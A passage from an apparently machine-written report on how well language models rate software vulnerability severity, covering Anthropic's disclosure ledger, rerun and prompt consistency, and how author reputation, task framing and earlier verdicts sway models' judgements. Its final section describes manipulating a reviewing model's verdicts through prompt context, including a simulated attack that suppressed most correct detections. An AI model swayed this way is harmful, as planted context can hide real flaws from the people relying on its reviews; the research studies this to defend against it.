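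The researchers tried Claude Opus 5.5 on the four reports from the separate trial. They gave it a tool for running code and the text of the CVSS specification, and let it mark any metric as undetermined. Four reports are too few to measure accuracy, and the trial can't separate the effect of a better model from that of the tools.

Opus 5.5 made no arithmetic mistakes. It also answered the Microsoft Word question correctly, but it may have memorized the answer, since the example appears verbatim in the specification. A fairer test would use a flaw that FIRST has never published.

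The model still counted possible harm in at least one case. On the email report, it reasoned that an attacker who changes the address could request a password reset and take over the account, so it rated confidentiality and integrity High and gave a score of 6.1. The reporter hadn't suggested this, so the model can't have been repeating an exaggerated claim. Rewriting the report in a fixed structure reduced the score to 4.2. More capable models may be more prone to counting possible harm, because they are better at working out what an attacker could do next.

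The score of 6.1 is 2.6 points above the NVD's score but 2 points below Huntr's, so whether it is too high depends on which of the two a benchmark uses as its label.

Opus 5.5 gave the report about overwriting files a score of 9.1. This score fits a vector with High integrity and availability impacts but no loss of confidentiality, so the model probably avoided the mistake the older models made on this report.

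The biggest change was in how the model handled missing information. Opus 5.5 marked Attack Vector and Privileges Required as undetermined for all three reports about software libraries, as did Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that had no tools. When Sanvito and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar option, it used that option in about 1% of cases. Even a better model can't determine how other programs will use a library, but marking a metric as undetermined can show the analyst which fact to look up.

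## Model ratings checked by security firms and software maintainers

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for unknown vulnerabilities and hires outside security firms to check the findings. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated High or Critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 1,587 of these (90.6%) were real flaws, and that the reviewers confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as High or Critical. The reviewers therefore confirmed about 69% of the real flaws as High or Critical.

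This tests calibration on mostly new flaws, so few had a published score that the model could repeat. In other counts from the same programme, the share that held up ranges from 56% or less to 96%, mainly because the counts include different findings and rely on different judges.

### Why April looked better than May

Anthropic's first figures were more favorable. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The contractors chose the same severity level as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

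The gap between April's 89% and May's 69% understates the difference, because the May measure is more lenient. If a reviewer lowers a Critical rating to High, that is a mismatch under the April measure but a confirmation under the May measure.

The mix of bugs may have changed. The April article deals mostly with memory errors, which the tool AddressSanitizer can confirm automatically when the program crashes. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects. If the later findings included more flaws in permissions and logins, their severity would have depended more on what each user is normally allowed to do, which a crash report doesn't show.

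The samples may also have been selected differently. In April, contractors validated reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers, so the 198 may not have included findings already known to be trivial. The May figures cover every High or Critical finding that reviewers had assessed, including false alarms. Anthropic's later data make a difference in selection more plausible.

### What the public ledger leaves out

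Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard and a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report to maintainers. The dashboard compares Claude's first severity rating with the reviewing firm's. As of 2 November 2026, the comparison covers 1,868 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low | Same level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
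| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

The ratings match exactly for 88.0% of the findings and are within one level for 97.9%, almost the same as in April. Rating every finding High would have matched 65% of them, and kappa is about 0.78, so the agreement is well above chance.

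But the overall figure mostly reflects the High ratings. The firms lowered 132 of the 302 Critical ratings, usually to High. Carlini and colleagues had suggested that if the April results held, the remaining findings would include over a thousand more Critical vulnerabilities. At the rate in this table, the firms would agree with about 560 of every thousand Critical ratings.

The firms confirmed 1,373 of Claude's 1,430 High and Critical ratings (96%) as High or above. That is hard to reconcile with the 69% from May. By then, reviewers had judged 493 flaws to be real but had not confirmed Claude's High or Critical ratings for them. The November table contains only 57 findings that a firm lowered from High or Critical to Medium or Low, so it must omit most of the 493.

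The likely reason is that Anthropic prioritizes reporting High and Critical flaws. Firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, but the table includes fewer than a third of them. Its total is very close to the 1,862 findings that Anthropic lists as reported to maintainers after a firm's review. A finding that a firm downgrades is therefore less likely to be reported and counted against the model.

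Suppose firms review 100 High ratings on real flaws, confirm 70 and lower 30 to Medium. If Anthropic reports all 70 confirmed ratings but only 3 of the lowered ones, 96% of the ratings in the ledger (70 of 73) will have held, even though the firms confirmed only 70% of the ratings they reviewed.

Selection may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic reviewed a few of the May findings itself, and firms can revise their ratings. Anthropic also counts duplicates of known bugs as real flaws, and reviewers may not have rated those. If so, 69% is somewhat too low an estimate of how often reviewers will uphold a High or Critical rating on a real flaw, but it is still a better estimate than 96%.

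### Ratings after publication

Maintainers have the final say on many findings, and they have judged the model's ratings less favorably than the firms have. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) compares the model's ratings of 27 published CVEs with later ratings from maintainers and independent CVSS scorers. Echo, a software supply chain company, compiled the figures.

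| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Maintainers and independent scorers | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The model's severity rating was right for 13 of the 27 flaws (48%), too high for 13 and too low for one. Only one of its eight Critical ratings held. The flaw it underrated, in the command-line tool jq, must have gone from Medium to High, because the model rated nothing Low and no flaw was raised to Critical.

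Sixteen of the 23 High and Critical ratings (70%) were confirmed as High or above. This is close to the 69% from May, although with 23 cases the margin of error is about 19 percentage points.

Echo doesn't seem to have picked unfavourable examples. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found that the ledger showed just 27 fixed findings in June, all with CVEs. The 27 were probably all the findings that Anthropic had made public.

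Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and tools for deciding what to fix first. In a later analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. So at most 56% (51.3/91.5) of the findings Claude rated High or Critical also got a High or Critical rating from the maintainers.

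Garrity doesn't say how many findings this covers, and the dashboard has no table of maintainers' ratings to check it against. Echo's count changed in the same direction, with the share of High and Critical ratings falling from 85% to 63%.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's rate of true positives (the share of reviewed findings that firms confirm as real) partly because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This argument is weaker, because the number of withdrawals is a poor measure of how often the model was wrong. Editing a finding's details can also cause its old entry to be withdrawn and replaced, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

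Garrity's complaint that the ledger omits CVSS vectors is fair. Without a vector, nobody can tell whether Claude misjudged the harm, the privileges an attacker needs, or something else. Claude, the firms and the maintainers also may not all have used the same scale.

### Two Critical ratings that fell

Temporal Server runs sequences of automated tasks, called workflows, and separates users' workflows into namespaces. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the public record of one finding, describes a flaw in how the server handles batch requests. The server checks the namespace in one field of the request but acts on the namespace in another field. It sends the command through an internal service that treats every caller as an administrator. Someone with access to one namespace could therefore delete workflows in another.

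Claude rated CVE-2026-5199 Critical, but Temporal scored it 2.3 (Low). One reason for the low score is that the attacker needs write permission in some namespace on the same server and must know or guess the victim's workflow IDs, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026). Another is that the server's internal components must have authority across namespaces, for example through an internal service the operator has deployed, according to the NVD record. The server holds this privileged credential, although Help Net Security's summary suggests that the attacker's namespace must hold it.

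Claude's report describes the internal service correctly, so Claude had not overlooked the mechanism. The code doesn't show how many installations use that service or whether an attacker could realistically learn the workflow IDs. Nobody had reproduced the attack when Anthropic sent the report, and the record lists no rating from an outside firm.

Temporal published its CVE on 1 April 2026, more than a month before Anthropic sent its report, so Claude's rating is unlikely to have influenced Temporal's. But Temporal was scoring its own product. The flaw also affected Temporal Cloud, its hosted service, when the attacker and the victim were on the same part of the infrastructure. Some customers might disagree with a Low rating for a flaw that lets a stranger delete their workflows.

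The second case is a flaw in MinIO, software that stores large amounts of data across several servers. It lets someone read files outside MinIO's storage folders through a channel the servers use to communicate with each other. Claude rated the flaw Critical, the reviewing firm High and the maintainer Medium, according to Vulners' copy of Anthropic's record.

To use the flaw, an attacker needs a login token signed with the root password for the server cluster. Installations on a single server aren't affected, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-42600*. Someone with that password can already do a lot of damage, which is a good reason to lower the score.

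The additional access the flaw gives an attacker depends on how MinIO is installed. According to Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation*, if MinIO runs under its own restricted user account, the attacker can read only that account's files, which may include encryption keys. If it runs as root in a container, which was long the default for the official Docker image, the attacker can read any file on the host machine. A rater who assumes MinIO runs as root in a container therefore has reason to give a higher score.

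The published CVSS 4.0 score is 6.9, a tenth of a point below High, so the firm and the maintainer may have disagreed much less than their labels suggest. Anthropic withdrew its record of the finding, *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), in August 2026, and the record no longer shows the three ratings.

Deployment assumptions also cause many of the disagreements between people. In both cases, a model given a description of typical installations might have come closer to the maintainer's rating, but it would still have had to choose which installation to score.

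### Projects with their own severity rules

Anthropic attributes much of the disagreement to project-specific severity rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. Anthropic says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they take these rules into account.

In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the developers rate 180 of the 271 bugs that the model found for Firefox 150 as High, 80 as Moderate and 11 as Low. They rate none as Critical, because Mozilla makes no technical distinction between High and Critical and reserves Critical for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. A model that rated a newly discovered Firefox bug Critical would therefore almost certainly be wrong under Mozilla's rules, however dangerous the bug was.

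Mozilla rates bugs High based on predictable crash symptoms, such as a program using memory after releasing it. It generally doesn't build an attack to find out whether a bug is exploitable, since that would take time away from finding and fixing others. A model that assumes the worst about memory errors should therefore agree with Mozilla often, but we can't check this because Mozilla hasn't published the model's own ratings.

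Bugs of the same type can receive any severity rating. In an out-of-bounds write, a program writes data past the end of its allotted memory. Anthropic's list of published CVEs includes out-of-bounds writes rated Low in wolfSSL, Medium in LibreOffice, High in ImageMagick and Critical in FreeRDP. These flaws differ in how an attacker can reach them and how much data the attacker can overwrite, so the type of bug alone doesn't justify a severity rating.

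Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the last High-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was published in October 2023, and that all those found in the last few years have been Low or Medium. When someone ran Mythos Preview on curl in May 2026, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, which they rated Low. Of the others, three were false positives that described limitations already documented, and one was an ordinary bug.

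Stenberg doesn't give the model's severity ratings for the five findings, so the scan mainly tests whether they were real. Five findings are also too few to contradict the firms' 90.6%. Real findings can still be minor. In an AI bug-finding effort described in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 41 of 45 findings identified actual problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial.

OpenAI has tried to supply the missing context with Codex Security, a security tool that writes a threat model of each project. Users can edit the threat model, and the tool refines it using their corrections to severity ratings. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* claims that findings with over-reported severity fell by more than 90% during testing.

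OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how often the tool still overrates flaws. A fall from 50% to 5% and a fall from 10% to 1% would both fit the claim. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the tool underrates flaws, and a tool could cut overrating by giving everything a lower score. The approach is still sensible, because it gives the model the kind of information that was missing in the Temporal and MinIO cases.

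### The findings at the bottom of the queue

Field data provide much more information about overrating than underrating, because reviewers start with the findings the model rated most serious. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them High or Critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those, or 28%. Help Net Security reports a total of 1,900 reviewed candidates, which means reviewers had assessed only about 148, or less than 1%, of the 16,817 candidates rated Medium or Low.

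If the model had rated a dangerous flaw Low, people would have been unlikely to notice. If even 2% of the Medium and Low candidates deserved a higher rating, they would include more than 300 serious flaws.

Of the 438 findings in the November table that Claude had rated Medium or Low, firms raised 38 (about 9%) to High or Critical. Three of the 38 went from Low to Critical. This rate probably doesn't apply to the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic had chosen to report the 438, and a finding is more likely to be reported if a firm upgrades it.

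Mythos Preview also removes some findings before people see them. Carlini and colleagues describe a final step in which the model checks whether each bug report is "real and interesting", to filter out minor problems that affect very few users. A serious flaw that the model wrongly rates as minor could therefore be missing from the severity statistics.

Anthropic could measure underrating properly by having firms review a random sample of the Medium and Low candidates, and some that the final step removed. A few hundred reviews would be enough to show whether underrating was common. But the firms have limited time, and most of these reviews would probably confirm that the flaw was minor.

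### How independent the reviewers are

Firms and Claude agree on the exact severity level far more often than the professionals surveyed by Wunder and colleagues agreed with each other (41%). The higher agreement is unsurprising because that survey used difficult cases, whereas most findings on Anthropic's ledger are rated High. The firms also reproduce the flaws, which should make their ratings better informed.

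Another possibility is that Claude's rating influences the firms. Anthropic records the rating on the report before any outside review and doesn't say that it hides the rating from the firms. If a reviewer sees "High" and has no strong reason to object, the easiest choice is to leave it. Hiding the rating in a random half of the reviews would show how much it influences reviewers.

The model might also give a different rating on a second run. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that severity rankings varied even with the same prompt. The ledger's agreement figures use only the first rating.

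Anthropic pays the firms and benefits from publicity about how many serious flaws its models find. But the firms lowered 169 of Claude's ratings in the November table and raised only 56, which is the opposite of what you'd expect if they were inflating ratings to please their client.

When maintainers ask for findings immediately, Anthropic sends them without an outside check. By May it had sent 1,129 findings this way, of which Claude rated 175 High or Critical. Anthropic estimates that it had disclosed 530 High or Critical bugs in total by then, using Claude's rating for any of these unchecked findings that had no other. Up to a third of the 530 could therefore rest on Claude's judgement alone.

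Maintainers are more independent of Anthropic, but they have reasons to prefer lower ratings. A Critical flaw can embarrass a project and force its developers to drop other work. Stenberg says curl now receives more than one security report a day, and that he spends almost every working day on them. Ayala and colleagues found in interviews that many maintainers also lack security training. Maintainers' ratings are a second opinion from people who know the software well, but they can be wrong.

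For vulnerabilities it reports from January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is Critical or High and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw Medium instead of High will usually get 15 more days to fix it. If maintainers' ratings fall further below Claude's in 2027, the new deadlines could be part of the reason.

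## Whether scores hold across runs and prompts, and whether stated confidence can be trusted

If a model rates a flaw Medium today and High tomorrow on the same evidence, at least one of the ratings is wrong. Repeating or rewording a question can therefore expose unreliable ratings without needing a reference label. In tests, models usually repeated most of their verdicts when the prompt was identical, but changing the prompt sometimes changed the results a lot. Limited evidence suggests that models' stated confidence is often too high.

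### Repeating the same prompt

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A temperature of 0 should remove the randomness, but small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still change an answer.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) measured the stability of security verdicts on 200 "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. At temperature 0, the verdict changed for 11 skills (5.5%) on a second run and for 18 (9%) when the researchers reworded the prompt. Seven skills were in both groups, while only about one would be expected by chance. Most of the instability therefore came from borderline cases, and a second run is an easy way to find some of them.

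Results vary more when the model has to find the flaws as well as judge them. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) used gpt-5-mini to scan the same version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but not always the same ones. Findings supported by several of the model's judgements within a run appeared in all ten runs 73% of the time, compared with 15.8% for findings supported by only one. Severity counts could mislead in the same way, since a model might rate 40 flaws High in every run without choosing the same 40.

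Findings that recur may also be more trustworthy. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code five times. Of the findings that matched those of Snyk's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the others. Snyk sells that scanner, though, and some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws it missed.

### Ten reruns and ten experts

In *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs*, Unal and Celiktas (2026) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with ten senior security analysts on 15 scenarios. They used their own risk scheme instead of CVSS. The models and the analysts picked values for the scheme's metrics, and a formula turned these into a score from 0 to 10.

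Each model assessed every scenario ten times at a temperature of 0.1. On average, 97.4% of GPT-4o's metric choices and 98.2% of Gemini's matched that model's most common choice. The scheme has 31 metrics, so GPT-4o differed from its usual answer on nearly one metric per run.

The models' scores correlated with the analysts' median at 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Gemini. These figures are high partly because the scenarios range from an isolated computer used for kitchen menus to the SolarWinds attack, and such extremes are easy to rank. Twelve of the scenarios also recreate well-known incidents, so the models and the analysts probably knew how much damage followed.

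The analysts' scores were also closely correlated with each other. The study reports that Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a panel's scores rise and fall together, was 0.996. With ten raters, this implies a correlation of about 0.96 between two typical analysts. Neither figure shows whether the analysts agreed on severity level, because both can be high even if one analyst always scores too high.

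The study doesn't report how often the severity levels matched, but it does report average errors. GPT-4o differed from the analysts' median by 0.60 points on average, and Gemini by 0.66. An error of that size could turn an 8.6 into a 9.2, moving it from High to Critical on the CVSS scale. Gemini scored above the median in 14 of the 15 scenarios. GPT-4o's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, but the published averages imply that it was about 0.9 points too low in the six scenarios where it scored below the median.

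The isolated kitchen computer shows most clearly that a consistent score can still be wrong. GPT-4o scored it 2.8 and Gemini scored it 5.4, and each model gave nearly the same score every time.

Unal and Celiktas also found that the models' scores varied less across runs than the ten analysts' scores differed from one another. But this compares one model's consistency with the agreement between different people. They could have measured each analyst's consistency by asking them to score the scenarios twice.

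Some of the models' apparent judgement came from rules in the prompt, including one about computers with no network connection. Adding the rules lowered both models' scores for an offline server and a false alarm from about 8.6 to between 3.6 and 5.4. This improved the scores for these unusual cases, but the rules also increased GPT-4o's average error on the 15 main, more ordinary scenarios from 0.40 to 0.61 points.

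### Five identical wrong answers

Suppose a medical monitor has a service port, and anyone who plugs a cable into it can copy all the patient records. The attacker needs physical access and can only read data, so the correct vector is AV:P/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, which scores 4.6 (Medium).

A model reads "port" as a network port and chooses AV:N. It gets the other seven metrics right, but this error raises the score to 7.5 (High). If it makes the same mistake in five runs, its consistency is 100%, its accuracy is 0% and its average error is +2.9 points. Averaging the five answers or taking the majority doesn't correct the error.

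A second model scores the flaw 4.6 three times and 7.5 twice. It is less consistent than the first model but more accurate, and the majority score of 4.6 is correct. Its split scores also give the analyst a reason to check the attack vector, while the first model's scores give none.

Five matching runs on one flaw are weak evidence of consistency. A model that gives its usual answer 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of giving it five times in a row (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Scoring 100 flaws twice each is more informative than scoring one flaw 200 times.

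Sometimes the benchmark label is wrong. For CVE-2025-3484, one benchmark's answer key lists a local attack vector and required user interaction, but most of the models Berriche and colleagues tested chose a network attack with no user interaction. The CNA's published vector matched the models' answer. When several models consistently disagree with a label, the original record is worth checking, even though the models are usually wrong in such cases.

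### How a rerun differs from a human retest

When security professionals rescored vulnerabilities after nine months, they repeated their severity level in 57% of cases. The figures for the models in the Işık study were 97% and 98%, but the two tests have little in common except that both asked the same rater the same question more than once.

A model may be rerun a minute later, unchanged and with no memory of its first answer. The professionals had nine months to forget their assumptions, learn the scoring rules or change jobs, and some of their revised scores were probably corrections. They also scored cases chosen to be difficult. The 57% is based on severity levels, while the Işık figures are based on individual metrics.

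Lowering the temperature can also make a model's answers more consistent without giving it any more information about the flaw. A model that assigns two values nearly equal probability may still choose the same one every time.

A closer equivalent would be to give a model the same difficult cases again several months later, through the same service. By then the provider might have updated the model, a change that a company relying on it would also face. Rewording the question is a quicker substitute because it at least makes the model process a different text.

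### Twelve prompts for the same decision

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the prompt affects decisions under SSVC, which uses a decision tree to recommend an action. Four models answered questions about 384 vulnerabilities, using twelve prompts. Eight varied only the instructions, for example by asking the model to play a role, plan its steps or criticise its first answer. The other four included worked examples. None of the prompts was designed to suggest a particular answer.

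The table shows F1 scores for two of the SSVC questions. Exploitation covers whether attack code is public or attackers are already using the flaw, and Technical Impact covers whether the attacker gains total or only partial control. Missed cases and false alarms both lower an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Exploitation, instructions only | Exploitation, with examples | Technical Impact, instructions only | Technical Impact, with examples |
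|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.13 to 0.26 | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.52 to 0.64 |

GPT-4o mini's score on Exploitation ranged from 0.13 to 0.63, mostly because some prompts included examples. Examples give the model new information about how to apply the categories, so a large improvement isn't a sign of instability. Changing only the instructions moved the scores by 0.13 at most. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation between runs, but readers can't check this because the researchers ran each prompt three times and published only a combined score.

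No prompt was best for everything. Examples with step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini their highest scores on Exploitation and their lowest on Technical Impact, so a team that picks its prompt by testing one question could get worse answers to another. Feng and colleagues' tests on bug bounty reports also showed that prompts matter much more for some models than others.

Gemini's final recommendations matched the reference decision in 54% of cases, and those of the other three models matched in 19% to 28%. All four did worse than always recommending Track, the least urgent action, which would have matched in 79% of cases. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

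Al Haddad and colleagues also told the models that they worked for a small-town leisure centre, a supermarket chain or a country's only power company, which should have affected their answers. The reference decision was Track for 96% of vulnerabilities at the leisure centre, but for only 48% at the power company. For both organisations, Claude 3 Haiku recommended Act, the most urgent action, in 62% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 42%. This stability means that the models ignored relevant information, though it would count in their favour in a rewording test.

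### Formatting and neighbouring items

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tests eight small models on classifying six threats to 5G phone networks using STRIDE, a scheme with six overlapping categories such as spoofing and tampering. It notes that small changes in wording, spacing and line breaks can affect the answers, but it doesn't measure those effects separately.

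The chat template is the set of hidden markers that separate the instructions from the user's message. Removing it cut the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 45% to 20%, because half its answers became unusable. But for Llama 3.1 8B with examples in the prompt, removing the template raised the score from 56% to 69%. Random sampling cut the score of one version of Llama 3.2 1B from 51% to 9%, as most of its answers became unusable.

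These percentages are F1 scores, reduced for unusable answers. Assigning all six categories to every threat would have scored 56%, and only 8 of the 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings did better. With only six threats, changing one category can move the score by about four points. The study gives good reason to watch for formatting problems in small models, but little evidence about the large models that most companies use.

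Judging several items in one prompt saves money but can change the verdicts. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), models judged harmful comments and graded short student answers in batches of 25. Randomly regrouping the same items changed 11% to 22% of decisions for five small models and 6% to 15% for four larger ones. That was at least four percentage points more than the change from rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

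The researchers traced the effect to both the neighbouring texts and the model's earlier verdicts. Severity ratings could be affected in the same way if a team pastes in a list of vulnerabilities, though the researchers didn't test this.

Small effects on a score can change many decisions because some items fall close to a cut-off. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, moving items to new batches changes 4.5% of decisions at a cut-off in the middle of the range. CVSS severity levels are also separated by cut-offs, so a small change in score can move an item to a different level.

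### Confidence and the hit rate

A model's confidence can be taken from a percentage it states or from the probability it assigned to its answer as it wrote it. The second measure can mislead, as one student answer in Xie and Alanwar's study shows. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct with a probability of 0.97 when grading it alone. It then marked the same answer partially correct in one batch and correct in another, both times with a probability of 1.00. The probability reflected how strongly the model favoured a verdict in that prompt, not the chance that the verdict was right.

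*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 cyber threat reports and found them inconsistent and overconfident. Adding examples or fine-tuning the models only partly helped. The task differed from severity scoring, and the models are now old.

Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* and found that few report calibration. Only seven of the 23 made their code, data or prompts public, so it would be hard for others to test calibration themselves.

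A simpler way for a model to express doubt is to decline to answer, but this helps only if its remaining answers are more reliable. Al Haddad and colleagues allowed "Unknown" as an answer, and DeepSeek-R1 gave no usable recommendation in 47% of cases. Of the recommendations it gave, only 41% were correct and 55% were too urgent. The small models in Pourhanifeh and colleagues' study never expressed uncertainty.

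A stated confidence also has to refer to something specific. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of the eight CVSS metrics would get the whole vector right only 43% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9^8 = 0.43), so "90% confident" could be accurate for one metric and far too high for the vector. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes asking for separate probabilities, such as the chance that an attack exposed secrets, and combining them with the CVSS calculator. This would at least show the analyst which judgement is doubtful.

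Disagreement over the reference labels also limits how confident a model should be. NVD analysts often disagree with Huntr's severity levels, so a model that claims 90% confidence in most of its predictions of Huntr's levels is probably overconfident, even if it understands the flaws perfectly.

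## How author reputation, task wording and earlier verdicts change a model's judgement

Language models often change their verdict on a piece of code when only the accompanying information changes. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether functions were safe or vulnerable, while varying what the prompt said about the author, the task or an earlier scan. Alarming information usually made the models flag more vulnerable functions, but also about as many additional safe ones.

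The experiment asked for a verdict of safe or vulnerable, not a severity score, so it is only indirect evidence about CVSS ratings.

### Changing the context but not the code

The main test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 sound counterparts from PrimeVul, a public collection. Shahriar and colleagues also tested 1,242 Java functions and 970 Python functions, but all of these were vulnerable, so this part of the test couldn't measure false alarms. For each kind of context, they wrote two pairs of prompts.

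| What the prompt described | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's security background | Principal security engineer, formerly at Google's Project Zero | Newly hired junior developer |
| Author's general reputation | Long-time contributor known for efficient code | First-time contributor with a history of inefficient code |
| Consequences of the review | Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach |
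| Task | Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify possible violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier verdict, explicit | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Earlier verdict, implied | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass |

A neutral prompt simply asked for a review.

Psychologists have long studied the same influences in people. In the halo effect, a good impression of someone in one respect improves judgements of their unrelated qualities. In the framing effect, people respond differently to the same facts depending on their presentation. In the anchoring effect, the first figure or opinion people see pulls their judgement towards it. In one experiment, people who had just seen the random number 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while those who had seen 10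 estimated 25%.

The researchers' main measure is the recall gap, which is recall with the alarming prompt minus recall with the reassuring one. If a model flags 60% of the vulnerable functions with the alarming prompt and 45% with the reassuring one, the gap is 15 points. They calculate the gap in false positive rates the same way, using the sound functions.

They also divide the size of each recall gap by the model's recall with the neutral prompt and call the result susceptibility. If a model catches half of the flaws with that prompt, a 15-point gap is a susceptibility of 30%.

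### How far the verdicts moved

Average susceptibility was 33.2% for task framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. These averages give extra weight to models that normally catch few flaws. A 20-point gap in recall would count as 61% for DeepSeek V3.1, which caught 33% of the C and C++ flaws with the neutral prompt, but only 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 92%. The table therefore gives the recall gaps in percentage points for the C and C++ functions.

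| Model | Author: security | Author: general | Consequences | Task | Verdict: explicit | Verdict: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | +13 | +21 | +36 | +15 | +9 | +10 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 | +46 | +35 | +30 | +41 | +20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 | +17 | +20 | +22 | +25 | +17 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +22 | +11 | +26 | +30 | +28 | +10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 | +26 | +30 | +26 | −9 | +22 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | +1 | +21 | +11 | −9 | 0 |
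| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 0 | +14 | +17 | +28 | +10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | 0 | +20 | +6 | +4 | +8 |

The author's reputation changed the five open-weight models' results by 11 to 46 points, but changed those of the three commercial models (GPT, Claude and Gemini) by less than 5. In some tests, the effect was reversed for GPT and Claude, which flagged more code when it was credited to the security engineer than to the junior developer. This reversal is doubtful for C and C++, because the difference changed direction for both models when the researchers set the temperature to 0. It is clearer in Java, where Claude flagged 71% of the vulnerable functions credited to the engineer, 61% of those credited to the junior developer, and 54% when the prompt named no author.

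Shahriar and colleagues argue that Claude's gap in C and C++ is tiny because two opposing effects nearly cancel out. Claude caught 12 flaws only when the junior developer was the author, and 15 others only when the engineer was. Chance could also explain this, because those 27 changes are about 6% of the vulnerable functions, and 5.5% of verdicts changed in the earlier test of add-ons for AI agents when researchers repeated the same prompt.

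Framing moved every model in the same direction in all three programming languages. In C and C++, the warning about a breach barely changed average recall from the neutral prompt, but the remark about preventing delays lowered it by 25 points. The warning may add little because the models already treat a missed flaw as serious when asked for a security review. Changing the task wording to ask for violations raised recall by 16 points, while asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by about 4.

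The models differed most in how they responded to an earlier verdict. Claude's judgements of C and C++ code barely changed with the author, but they moved 28 points towards an explicit verdict. GPT-5.2 flagged less code when the prompt said an analysis had marked it VULNERABLE. Mistral's judgements moved towards the implied verdict but away from the explicit one.

Context had more influence when the flaw was hard to see. The author's reputation changed recall by an average of 17 points on flaws that require the reviewer to follow values through the function, such as a possible division by zero, but by 9 points on flaws with more recognisable patterns, such as freeing the same memory twice. The effect of earlier verdicts differed similarly between the two kinds of flaw.

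Most of these gaps are too large to be noise, since 133 of the 144 across the three languages were statistically significant and repeated runs typically varied by only about 3 points. An attacker could exploit these effects. In a simulated code review, Shahriar and colleagues suppressed up to 97% of a model's previously correct detections.

### More flags without better judgement

LLaMA 3.3's response to the explicit earlier verdict shows why higher recall can be misleading. These counts follow from the published percentages.

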